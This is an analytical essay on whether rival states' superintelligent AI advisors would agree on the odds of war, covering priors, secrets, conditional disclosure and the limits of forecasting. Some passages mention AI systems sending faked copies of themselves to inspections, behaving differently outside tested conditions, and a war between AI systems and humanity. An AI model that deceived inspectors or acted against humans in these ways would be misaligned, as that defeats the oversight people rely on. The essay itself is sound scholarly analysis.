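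Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator. If the translator is c bits long, one machine's prior for any series of observations is never less than the other's divided by 2^c. This limit is the same for all observations, so the two machines' forecasts will converge given enough evidence. But even a 100-bit translator allows the priors to differ by a factor of about 10^30, and a war with untried weapons may provide far too little evidence to make the choice of machine irrelevant. Two advisors could agree to use the same reference machine, but a machine chosen for convenience would give a prior as arbitrary as any other.

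### War as a source of shared evidence

If peace provides too few trials, fighting may provide them. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models a war as a random walk, a process that moves back and forth in uncertain steps, and the two nations bargain as they fight. They have different priors about who would win if they fought to a decisive end. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) describes this disagreement as one of the model's fundamental potential causes of war. Its stated aim is to explain how rational opponents settle such disagreements while fighting.

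In their model, a later dispute is less likely to lead to war if the previous war was long. If war does break out again, it tends to be shorter when the previous war was longer and more costly. This may be because a longer war leaves less to disagree about. In the drone example, if each battle counts as one trial, the advisors are still 40 points apart after 5 battles but only 10 points apart after 50.

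Fey and Ramsay reply that much of this doesn't require different priors. They give an example with a common prior and six equally likely states of the world, in which A wins a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A thinks that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and B thinks that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that the state isn't 3. A's estimate remains 1/3, but B's rises to 1/2, so two rational sides that had agreed now disagree after learning the same thing.

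So if two advisors react differently to the same battle, their governments can't conclude that the advisors have different priors. The advisors may just have different private information, in which case more communication could bring their estimates closer. Fey and Ramsay mainly argue that assuming common priors leads to better explanations, because it forces a theorist to say what each side knew. They don't show that real rivals have common priors.

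Superintelligent advisors could simulate 50 battles, but each would have to take its assumptions about untried weapons from its own prior. Only real trials, or physical tests that both accept as realistic, would provide independent evidence.

### Treating different priors as different values

We can always redescribe a difference in priors as a difference in values, provided that neither side gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. A rational agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results, so doubling an outcome's probability has the same effect on the agent's decisions as doubling its value. We could describe A's advisor as putting the attack's chance of success at 50%, and its government as caring four times as much about what happens if the attack works as about what happens if it doesn't. The two advisors would then have the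 same prior, and only their governments' values would differ.

This redescription doesn't create a deal by itself, because it leaves every decision unchanged. With costs of 10% for each side, A originally demands at least 80% − 10% = 70% of the prize, and B will give at most 20% + 10% = 30%. The new description puts the chance that A's attack works at 50%, so to match A's original decisions, outcomes must count 1.6 times as much if the attack works and 0.4 times as much if it fails. War is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 90% − 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% = 70% to A, as before, so A still rejects every division that B would offer.

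It does suggest another kind of deal, though. If A cares more about the world where the attack works and B about the world where it fails, each can have more of the prize in the world it cares more about. Suppose they agree to run a realistic test, then give A 90% of the prize if the attack works and 10% if it fails, with B getting the rest. A originally put an 80% chance on the attack working, so it expects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. B also expects 74%, because it put an 80% chance on the attack failing. Both prefer this bet to war, which is worth only 70% to each.

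The bet requires a test that would settle the question without a war, and A might have to reveal its weapon to run one. The side that lost the test would also have to hand over most of the prize, and it might refuse if it could fight instead, especially if it thought the test was unrealistic. This is a commitment problem, which the advisors can't solve by redescribing their priors.

In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson objects to the redescription itself. If it lets theorists assume common priors in every case, it equally lets them assume different ones. Calling an event unlikely is also different from calling it unimportant. This distinction affects how a disagreement might end. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* suggests that two people whose beliefs differ only by genetic chance could reasonably average those beliefs, but that averaging their values doesn't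 seem as reasonable. A's advisor would have a reason to reconsider its 80% if it learned that the figure came from a random seed, but its government might see no reason to compromise if it described the figure as a value.

### What equal capability implies

Equally capable advisors can start from different priors. Suppose one advisor gave each of many past events an 80% chance, the other gave each a 20% chance, and half of the events happened. Both have an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34, so they are equally accurate even though they disagreed by 60 percentage points every time.

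However, these two advisors are not very good. Anyone who had said 50% each time would have had an average squared error of only 0.25, so both could improve by moving towards the middle. A highly capable advisor would notice this in its record and correct for it. If the evidence supports one best estimate and each advisor is within 5 points of it, they can't be more than 10 points apart. Agreement therefore depends more on both advisors being very good than on their being equal. Two superintelligences of somewhat unequal ability might agree more closely than two equally matched human analysts.

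Harsanyi's followers and critics disagree about whether a best estimate exists, and the answer may vary from question to question. For missile reliability or the supply needs of an armoured division, the public record is long enough to outweigh most reasonable priors. Two advisors would probably also have learned from much of the same history and physics, which should bring their starting points closer together, though only measurement can show how close.

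The risk is greatest for a surprise attack with a weapon that nobody has used before. The advisors would have few relevant trials, so much of each estimate would come from its prior. If the attack would bring only small losses, even a small gap between the estimates could rule out a deal. Hanson's argument gives advisors a reason to distrust arbitrary differences between their priors, but nobody has shown that it would bring their estimates close enough for a deal.

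## Military secrets and data that only one side has

Even two advisors with the same prior would have to learn each other's estimates before they could agree, and their leaders control what the rival hears. Those leaders have reasons to bluff, but even if nobody lied, they would have a reason to keep secrets, because some advantages disappear once the other side learns about them.

### Secrets that disclosure destroys

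Suppose A's advisor has found a flaw in the software that runs B's air defences. A would win a war 70% of the time if it exploited the flaw, but only 40% of the time otherwise. B doesn't know about the flaw, so it puts A's chance at 40%. Each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the prize, so A wants at least 60% of the prize to settle, while B will give up at most 50%.

A could tell B about the flaw, but B would then repair it, and A's chance of winning really would be 40%. A stays silent because B would still give at most 50%, and A expects 60% from attacking while the flaw is there.

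A can't safely let its advisor announce the odds either. If B's advisor expects 40% and hears an honest 70%, it will look for an explanation, and an undiscovered flaw is an obvious one. B might then search its software or disconnect the whole network. Demanding 60% of the prize would give B much the same warning, so A may prefer to attack without demanding anything. Yet if B could bind itself not to repair the flaw, any division that gave A between 60% and 80% would be better for both sides than war.

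A loses more by speaking if B is more likely to repair the flaw before A can use it. The table covers the case where B believes the warning and A gives up its chance of a surprise attack, which was worth 60%.

| Chance that B repairs the flaw in time | A's chance of winning after the warning | Most B will give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 70% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |

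Some deals are better for A than a surprise attack if B has less than a two-thirds chance of repairing the flaw in time, but none are if the chance is higher.

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke similarly argue in an article for the Lowy Institute that a state that finds a secret weakness in an enemy's defences is tempted to save it for an attack, because the enemy would fix it if told. Advantages that everyone can see and nobody can easily undo usually lead to concessions instead. A large tank force is one example, since B can't eliminate it just by learning its size.

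States do reveal some of their secret weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the adversary may not be able to counter it. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken examines how the United States revealed aircraft such as the F-117 and B-2 for strategic effect.

A state can also show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Holmes (2020) gives the example of a long-range anti-ship missile in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long. A government could convince its rivals that the missile can hit ships hundreds of miles away while keeping the technical data secret. Holmes adds that complete secrecy has a military drawback, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

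This approach works less well for the flaw in B's software. If A proved that it could switch off B's radar, B would know which system to examine, and a demonstration might show B exactly where to look.

### When silence gives a side away

A side that can prove its strength without weakening itself may have to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this "unravelling" argument in 1981, and Clifton applies it to artificial general intelligences (AGIs) in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

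Suppose B's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, and A considers the three equally likely. Inspectors could find the true figure without learning anything else. If B lets them in, it gets a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning. If B refuses, its share equals its average chance of winning across the cases in which A expects it to refuse.

If every type refused, each would get 50%. But the strongest type could get 75% by letting the inspectors in, so it would. A refusal would then mean that B was one of the two weaker types, whose average is 37.5%, so the middle type would let them in too. Only the weakest type would still refuse, so A would know from a refusal that B was the weakest type.

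This would strongly support the convergence argument. The advisors would learn each side's strength without any government having to be generous or trusting, because staying silent would be taken as a sign of weakness.

However, B will prove its strength only if it gains by doing so. When A makes a single offer and gives each type only the least it will accept, the strongest type gets 65% whether it proves its strength or fights, so it has no reason to admit inspectors. Proof can also be expensive, and a government with a fixed budget might prefer a stronger army that it can't display to a weaker one that it can.

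*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) reviews other ways unravelling can fail. One is that A may not know whether B can prove anything. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 40% or a 70% chance of winning, and half the time it can't prove which. A strong B that can prove its strength will do so. When B stays silent, it is strong one third of the time and weak two thirds of the time, so its chance of winning averages 50%. If A offers 50%, a weak B accepts, but a strong B that can't prove its strength fights, because it will take no less than 60%.

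DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full unravelling under another condition, which is that no chain of types, each wanting to pass for the next, forms a cycle. Weak states want to look strong, but strong states don't usually want to look weak, so strength alone creates no cycle. The location of B's reserves does create one, because B wants A to think they are in the south if they are in the north, and vice versa. Neither type gains by telling the truth, so A learns nothing from B's silence.

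Real states may have mixed motives even about appearing strong. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) observes that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to reveal what their forces can do, but argues that strong and weak states may both conceal it anyway. A, with its secret flaw, could do so because it wants B to think it strong when they bargain but weak when B decides whether to inspect its software.

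A side may disclose true information to serve its own purposes. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by the worst result it could lead to. The other player truthfully commits to avoiding one bad result. The cautious player then changes its move, which raises the other player's payoff from 2 to 3. Even if a rival told an advisor only true things, the advisor would still have to consider why the rival chose to disclose them.

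### Agreeing on terms before revealing the secret

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way to share secrets that would be dangerous to reveal unconditionally. In their main example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, a country has an army that is either strong or weak, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors who assessed the army would inevitably learn where the vulnerable point was.

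In the earlier case, B is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. Suppose A would gain 10% of the prize's value and B would lose 15% if A hit the weak point, but A would lose 20% if it attacked the wrong place. A wouldn't guess, because it would lose 5% on average.

If B reveals nothing, A again gambles on an offer of 30%, and a strong B fights for an expected 60%. If a strong B admits inspectors, A offers 60% and then hits the weak point, which leaves B with 45%. B would rather fight, so war breaks out even though B could have proved everything.

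Conditional disclosure changes the order of events.

1. The two sides choose a rule for dividing the prize. For instance, B gets 65% if it is strong and 35% if it is weak, and A must leave the weak point alone.
2. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that the other side's device can read. A's device is bound to follow the rule.
3. B's device checks this. If A's device is bound, B's device discloses B's strength and, unavoidably, its weak point. If not, it discloses nothing and B acts as it would without a deal.
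4. A's device checks that the disclosure is genuine and carries out the terms.

Everyone does better than before. A strong B gets 65% instead of 60%, a weak B gets 35% instead of 30%, and A averages 50% instead of 45%. A weak B would prefer a strong B's share but can't get it, because the model allows incomplete disclosures but not false ones.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself if the other side tried to punish it, including peaceful outcomes in which nothing is wasted. Clifton concludes that agents who can make such commitments will fail to disclose conditionally only if disclosure isn't feasible.

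The theorem doesn't determine which rule the two sides will choose. If B is strong, both sides gain from any split that gives B between 60% and 80%, so A might build a device that commits it to giving B only 61% while B builds one that commits it to demanding 79%. Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict that better disclosure does not remove.

Each program may also wait for the other to go first, leaving both stuck in an endless loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that cooperate unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise cooperate only if the other program does. A shared random signal determines when the programs cooperate unconditionally, so both do so at the same moments. A cheat could occasionally exploit this unconditional cooperation.

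#### Passing on only what the bargain needs

B would be safer still if A never learned where the weak point was. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only the information needed for a bargain. The two advisors' copies could meet in a sealed facility and send out only the figure "65%". A would then learn that B was strong, but not where to strike.

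If B could prove its strength separately in this way, unravelling might be enough without any conditional commitment. But the two kinds of information may be hard to separate. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that an AI system that had to share its source code or all its neural network's parameters might expose weaknesses along with whatever it wanted to prove.

The flaw in B's air defences is harder to handle because even the final number reveals it. The sides could agree that A gets 70% if the copies confirm a flaw and 40% if they don't. But once B hears "70%", it can repair its software. It would then get 60% − 10% = 50% from war but only 30% from the deal, so it would want to break the deal. Sharing the secret would therefore replace an information problem with a commitment problem, unless B gave up control of the disputed territory, perhaps to a neutral force, before it heard the answer.

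Cryptography can help with part of this. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes commitment schemes in which a sender fixes a message without revealing it and later opens it, proving it hasn't changed. A could give B a sealed description of the flaw before they agreed on terms. Once A opened it, B would know that A hadn't made it up after the agreement, but B couldn't tell before agreeing whether the description was accurate.

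*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that inspecting code is not enough if some of it stays hidden or if someone can change it after the inspection. A would also have to prove that the copy it sent was genuine. It could send a convincing imitation of its advisor that knew nothing about the flaw, or send the real advisor while another system ran the war. B would need evidence about A's computers as well as the program it received.

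Superintelligences might solve these problems, but they might also become better at making fakes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), the published version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, presents such transparency as an upper limit on cooperation that the AI systems of its time could not reach. Clifton also worries that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build more transparent successors, and that a state that stopped to build such a successor might fall dangerously behind.

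### Having a third party simulate the war

The two sides could give all their secrets to a neutral third party with its own superintelligence instead of inspecting each other. The third party would simulate the war many times and announce the odds, and the two governments would divide the prize accordingly.

If the third party announces the odds before the governments have signed anything, B learns about the flaw and repairs it. The governments would therefore have to sign an agreement first, with terms for every possible result. The loser might then discover the winner's secret, as it would in a real war, but it would already have agreed to the terms for losing.

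Governments may refuse to sign, however. Suppose A is sure to win unless B has a secret way to disable A's computers, in which case the odds are even. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has one. If A accepts the simulation, it will get either 100% or 50% of the prize, for an average of 75%. But suppose A could instead search its computers thoroughly, repair whatever it found, and then fight, losing the equivalent of 5% of the prize to the search and 10% to the war. If the search was certain to succeed, A would end up with 85%. A would rather search and fight than accept the simulation as long as the search has more than a 60% chance of finding the weakness if there is one. A simulation is easiest to accept when neither side thinks it could find the other's secrets by searching.

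The third party also has to verify its inputs. B could submit the design of a weapon that doesn't work, or claim to have a hundred weapons when it has three. Some claims would need physical tests. Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, a computer simulation would hardly have persuaded a suspicious government that one would work, and a detailed enough explanation might have shown that government how to build its own.

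A trustworthy simulation might also have unwelcome effects. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports earlier work by Kovarik and colleagues, who found that letting agents simulate each other helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation but can leave them worse off by making new threats possible. In Meirowitz and Morelli's model of arming and conflict, outside interventions make conflict more likely if they indiscriminately make war less destructive. The model isn't about simulated wars, but it suggests a similar risk. If governments expected a bloodless simulation to settle every dispute, they might start more disputes, and some of these could turn into real wars when a loser refused to accept the result.

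### Whether superhuman analysis would make secrecy hopeless

The advisors wouldn't need any of these schemes if they could work out each other's secrets from the outside. A superintelligence could combine satellite images, shipping records, electricity use and scientific publications far more thoroughly than any intelligence agency. Large programmes are especially hard to hide because they need so many people and so much material. If each of 10,000 workers had a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a secret away in a given year, the secret would have about a 63% chance of getting out that year. The advisors wouldn't need to find everything, because a deal is still possible under some uncertainty if war would be destructive enough.

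Reconnaissance satellites provide some evidence of what happens when military secrets become harder to keep. Early and Gartzke compared data on which countries had such satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries that could spy from space were less likely to suffer a major attack by another country. The difference was statistically significant and remained after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. In an article for Good Authority, they add that a more limited test of commercial satellite images, which became widely available only around 2000, also pointed towards less aggression.

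This supports the idea that transparency prevents some wars, but it supports the convergence argument less strongly. Countries don't get satellites at random, so something else about the countries that have them could explain part of the result. Early and Gartzke's explanation is also mainly about surprise. An attacker that knows it is being watched expects a prepared defender and a harder fight. Satellites could therefore prevent attacks even if they didn't bring the two sides' estimates of the odds any closer.

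Early and Gartzke wrote the Good Authority article shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Satellites had shown the Russian build-up but not its purpose, which analysts were still unsure about. After the invasion, the two wrote in 360info that many observers had suspected Putin of bluffing. The United States and Britain had predicted some of the attacks well enough that Russian commanders had to change their plans, yet Russia still invaded. One war can't refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows how much can remain in dispute even when everyone can see a military build-up.

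#### What satellites can't see

AI may be among the hardest military capabilities to observe. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that a country can use satellites and public sources to estimate roughly how much computing power a rival's data centres have. It can't use them to learn which algorithms the data centres are running or what the resulting AI can do, especially if developers keep their best models for internal use. Delaney thinks spies inside the rival's leading project could provide much of this information. He also warns that greater transparency could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared.

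AI could also reduce the number of people who know a secret. If an AI designed a weapon and only 20 people knew about it, each with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of giving it away, the risk of a leak would be about 0.2% a year. A superintelligence could also plant false clues, which the rival's advisor would have to distinguish from real ones.

States may create new secrets because their rivals are good at prediction. In a 2008 model by the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states begin with no private information about their strength, but create uncertainty by arming unpredictably and keeping the results secret.

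The two-type example shows why. Suppose B starts with a 40% chance of winning but can secretly spend 10% of the prize on weapons that raise it to 70%. If A were sure B had armed, it would offer 60%, and B could save money by not arming. If A were sure B hadn't armed, it would offer only 30%, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 60% − 10% = 50%. So B can't settle on either choice.

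In equilibrium, B arms 60% of the time, and A makes the generous offer two thirds of the time. They go to war when B has armed and A makes the low offer, which happens in 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of cases. Even if A's advisor understood B's character and history perfectly, it would know only that there was a 60% chance that B had armed, unless it could detect the weapons.

B expects 50% of the prize in this equilibrium. If B armed openly, A would offer 60% and there would be no war, but B would still have only 50% after paying for the weapons. B therefore gains nothing on average from secrecy. But if showing the weapons would help A counter them even slightly, B would prefer to hide them and accept the risk of war.

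An advisor's knowledge can even hurt the side it serves if the rival knows the advisor has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which a defender must guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. An AI advisor always tells the defender the answer. The attacker expects this and chooses the move that works best against an informed defender, who gets a payoff of 2. Without the advisor, and with a large enough penalty for wrong guesses, the defender would decline to guess, the attacker would choose a different move, and the defender would get 3. So a government might have reasons to hide how much its advisor has discovered, as well as what it has discovered.

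### How long secrets would keep the estimates apart

Secrets about large forces would probably cause the least disagreement between the advisors. A superintelligent advisor could estimate the numbers of ships, factories and trained troops quite accurately, and the side that has them can usually prove they exist without losing them. When such a secret matters, for example because an army is moving at night, it may last only hours or days.

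A can also reveal a flaw in B's forces and keep most of its advantage if the flaw would take years to repair. For example, if B's submarines are noisy because of the shape of their hulls, B can't replace the fleet during a crisis. A can then reveal that it can track them, as long as it doesn't show B how to avoid its sensors.

Software flaws are a greater problem because B might repair one within hours of seeing it. B's advisor would be better placed to find them first, since it could examine B's code while A's advisor had to work from outside. But new software brings new flaws. Suppose A found one serious flaw a month on average, at random times. A would have at least one available about 10% of the time if each lasted three days before B repaired it, and about 86% of the time if each lasted 60 days. The advisors' estimates could then be far apart for most of a long rivalry, even though no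 secret lasted more than a few months.

The longest-lasting gaps would come from advantages that B can't find by searching but could quickly counter or copy if A revealed them. A new method of training AI could be one. B might see A's data centres and still not know that they had become ten times as effective, and A couldn't easily prove it without helping B to catch up. Such a secret could last until a spy stole it, B's advisor discovered the method independently, or A used the result. The advisors would be particularly likely to misjudge each other's abilities, because the algorithms that make them superintelligent are among the secrets their governments would most want to keep.

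## How far the outcome of a war can be forecast

Even if A and B had no secrets from each other, their advisors couldn't say for certain who would win. Fog might ground A's aircraft, or a lucky shot might sink B's flagship. Such chance events need not make the advisors disagree. If both know that fog covers the airfields on 30% of mornings, both allow for it in the same way. Even if the outcome were as unpredictable as a coin toss, they could easily agree that each side had a 50% chance of winning.

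Uncertainty about how war works is more likely to make the advisors disagree. Suppose there are two theories of drone warfare, one that drones favour the attacker and another that they favour the defender. A has an 80% chance of winning if the first theory is right and a 30% chance if the second is. A's advisor gives the first theory a 70% probability, so it puts A's chance at 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. B's advisor gives the first theory only a 30% probability, so it puts A's chance at 45%.

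The 20-point gap is the advisors' disagreement about the theories (40 points) multiplied by the difference between the chances the theories imply for this war (50 points). If the theories had implied chances of 60% and 50%, the same disagreement would have produced a gap of only 4 points. Past wars can show which theory is better, much as repeated trials made the two priors about a drone attack converge.

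### What the record of past conflicts can predict

Political scientists usually measure a country's power with an index that combines six figures. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, lists them as military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its share of the world total across all six. The capability ratio compares the scores of two countries.

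Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and clashes short of war. They then used the same six figures as separate predictors in a combination of several machine-learning models, which produced a probability that A would win if the two countries fought. This measure predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

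If the ratio removed 1% of the error in a simple guess, a measure that removed ten times as much would still leave 90%. But much of what had looked like the randomness of war came from a bad formula, and the record of past disputes was enough to show that. A superintelligence could also use far more than six figures, which don't measure terrain, training or generalship. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error it could remove.

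Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win full-scale wars, whether or not they were also richer or democratic. Individual wars can still be hard to forecast. If the stronger side won 60% of the time, its advantage would be obvious over hundreds of wars, but anyone who always predicted that the stronger side would win would be wrong 40% of the time.

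Newer work tries to measure what causes victory. Federle, Rohner and Schularick, in *Does Money Win Wars?*, studied more than 700 interstate disputes in which changes in commodity prices gave some governments windfalls. Because the disputes did not cause the price changes, the windfalls worked somewhat like an experiment. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, raising military spending by 10% of GDP increases the likelihood of success by 32 percentage points. Few governments could afford so large an increase, but if one did, two advisors that accepted this estimate would revise their estimates of A's chances by about the same amount.

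The losses that determine how far the advisors' estimates may differ are also hard to forecast. *Predicting the costs of war* trained algorithms on battle deaths in wars and fatal disputes between 1816 and 2007. The best one predicted deaths 25% better than a model with no information about the countries, and 9% better than a simple linear model. This improvement is useful, but two sides could still easily expect very different losses.

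Long wars of attrition may be easier to model. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (2023) describes a simple model of how resources turn into destruction, and the model closely reproduces the overall pattern of Japanese and American shipping losses in the Pacific War. Fitting a model to a past war is much easier than forecasting a future one, but the result suggests that the luck of individual battles partly averages out.

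This averaging can make two advisors disagree more. Suppose the battles are independent and A wins the war if it wins most of them. The table shows the chance of A winning the war, as estimated by A's advisor and by B's advisor.

| A's chance in each battle | 1 battle | 101 battles | 1,001 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 52% and 48% | 66% and 34% | 90% and 10% |
| 60% and 56% | 60% and 56% | 98% and 89% | both over 99.9% |

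In the first row, the advisors almost agree about each battle but disagree about which side is slightly better. Their forecasts are close for a short war, which depends heavily on luck, but diverge as the war gets longer and luck matters less. In the second row, both think A is better, so their disagreement hardly matters in a long enough war. Real battles aren't independent, since a side that loses its fleet in one can't use it in the next, but small differences in a model can build up in a similar way.

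People's expectations at the start of a war are a poor guide to how it will end. The Bulwark's review *Why War Still Surprises* quotes the historian Phillips O'Brien's view that how a war ends "bears very little resemblance" to what people imagined beforehand, and notes that this seems at odds with his book's subtitle, which promises to explain who wins wars and why. His judgement is about human forecasters, who may have missed a good deal that a superintelligence would notice.

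### Why the outbreak of war looks random

Even if advisors could forecast who would win, they might not be able to forecast which crises would lead to war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that rational states take everything they know about each other into account when they bargain. If state B openly buys more tanks, state A offers it better terms, so the tanks don't cause a war. A war starts when A misjudges what B will accept. If A's misjudgements followed a pattern, A would notice and correct for it, so the remaining errors must be unpredictable.

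Gartzke compares a rational state to an archer, who can allow for the usual wind but can't land every arrow in the same spot. Similarly, share prices already reflect what investors know, so only unexpected news moves them.

In Gartzke's example, A and B dispute $100, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost A $20. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum C, and only B knows it. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Gartzke calculated that they would fight half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected this, because A should demand less to reduce the risk of war. If C is more than $20, A's best demand is 40 + C/2 dollars, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/C. When C is $50, A demands $65 and they fight 30% of the time.

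The advisors agree perfectly about who would win, but A's advisor can't tell which 30% of cases will end in war. If it could learn through better analysis just whether B's cost was above or below $25, A would demand $75 from a high-cost B, which would accept, and $52.50 from a low-cost B, which would refuse one time in ten. The overall risk of war would fall from 30% to 5%.

Gartzke's argument also depends on states' beliefs being right on average. If most leaders are too optimistic, as Blainey thought, their errors follow a pattern that the advisors could correct for. The start of any remaining wars would be hard to predict, but their outcomes might not be. A could have a 90% chance of winning a war that began only because A demanded slightly too much.

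### Plans that depend on the other side's plans

Commanders also deliberately make war harder to predict. Suppose A can attack across a plain or through mountains, and B has only enough reserves to defend one route well. The table gives A's chance of winning.

| | B's reserves on the plain | B's reserves in the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks across the plain | 40% | 80% |
| A attacks through the mountains | 70% | 10% |

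Either side would exploit the other's choice if it could predict it, so both do best by choosing at random. B should put its reserves on the plain 70% of the time. A then wins 52% of the time whichever route it takes, since 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% and 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% are both 52%. Similarly, A should attack across the plain 60% of the time.

Both advisors can work out that A's chance is 52%, but neither can say who will win. If each side uses a physical random-number generator to make its choice, the other side can't predict that choice, however intelligent it is. For this reason, Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realized sooner that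 it was coming through the Ardennes and sent forces there, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

Neither advisor changes its estimate after learning its own side's plan, as in the earlier example of an attack in the north or south. If one route gave A a better chance, A would always take it instead of choosing at random.

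The two estimates can differ when one option costs more than the other. In the earlier example of secret arming, based on Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, B sometimes bought weapons that improved its odds. B's advisor knew whether B's chance of winning was 40% or 70%, while A's advisor could only give the average, 58%.

The estimates also differ if one side has a habit that only the other has noticed. Suppose B's generals keep the reserves on the plain 90% of the time. If A's advisor knows this, it recommends the mountains and expects A to win 64% of the time, while B's advisor still says 52% if it thinks its generals are choosing properly. The advisors also need to agree on the four percentages in the table. If they disagree about how many tanks the mountain roads can carry, randomising the plans won't make their estimates match.

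### Forecasts that change the war

The convergence argument requires the estimates to be common knowledge, but making them so may change what the two sides do. If an advisor announced A's route, B would move its reserves and spoil the forecast. Announcing odds of 52% would not change either side's plans, which already take those odds into account.

Other odds can change when a forecast is announced. Suppose A would win 70% of the time against B's peacetime army but only 40% if B mobilised, and B will mobilise only if the advisors' shared forecast gives A more than a 50% chance. Any forecast above 50% then lowers A's true chance to 40%, while any forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 70%, so no single number the advisors announce can be correct.

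If B responds more gradually, the advisors may be able to find a forecast that remains correct after they announce it. Suppose A's real chance of winning is 90% minus half the announced figure. Announcing 90% would lower the real chance to 45%, but announcing 60% would be correct. The advisors can also make their forecasts conditional, saying that A has a 70% chance if B doesn't mobilise and a 40% chance if it does. These forecasts stay accurate whether or not B mobilises, but the two governments then have to bargain about mobilisation as well as the prize.

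*Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, from the UN information centre UNRIC, notes that predictions of conflict have more impact as they become more precise. A government that might ignore a mediocre forecaster would probably act at once on a superintelligence's warning.

If a war moves fast enough, a forecast that two advisors agreed on in the morning could also be out of date by the evening. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) tried out strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models react to one another's moves. The results suggested a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day, though Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal.

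### Wars fought with advanced AI

AI weapons could leave the advisors with much more doubt about which model of war is right. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about a war between AI systems and people, but most of its reasons for thinking AI power is hard to measure also apply to a war between two states. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Much of the fighting might take place over computer networks, and there is little precedent for that. Developers can't simply read an AI system's plans from its inner workings, and the system may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, with unpredictable effects on the battle.

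A's advisor might therefore be unsure how A's own forces would perform. Goldstein notes that both sides may still agree on the odds if victory is equally hard for each to estimate. He expects AIs and humans to disagree because the two would analyse data differently, humans would be overconfident, and bluffing would work better when so little was certain. Two superintelligent advisors would presumably avoid overconfidence and might use similar methods. Bluffing would remain a problem, because B could claim to have an AI capability that A could not test.

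Weapons that nobody can yet describe are the hardest to include in a forecast. Weisiger mentions speculation about "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy, but points out that almost by definition we can't predict exactly what one would look like. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning with known weapons and would be certain to win with a wonder-weapon. If A's advisor thinks A has a 30% chance of getting one in time and B's advisor thinks the chance is 10%, they will put A's overall chance of winning at 65% and 55% respectively, and no series of past cases could show which estimate is right.

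Weisiger doubts that such weapons would be as decisive as people fear. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting. An AI cannot reliably get into computers that are physically disconnected from other networks, and an army that relies on AI-controlled machines can fight only as fast as its factories can replace them. If the new weapon raised A's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, the same disagreement about whether A would have it would make the estimates differ by only 2 percentage points.

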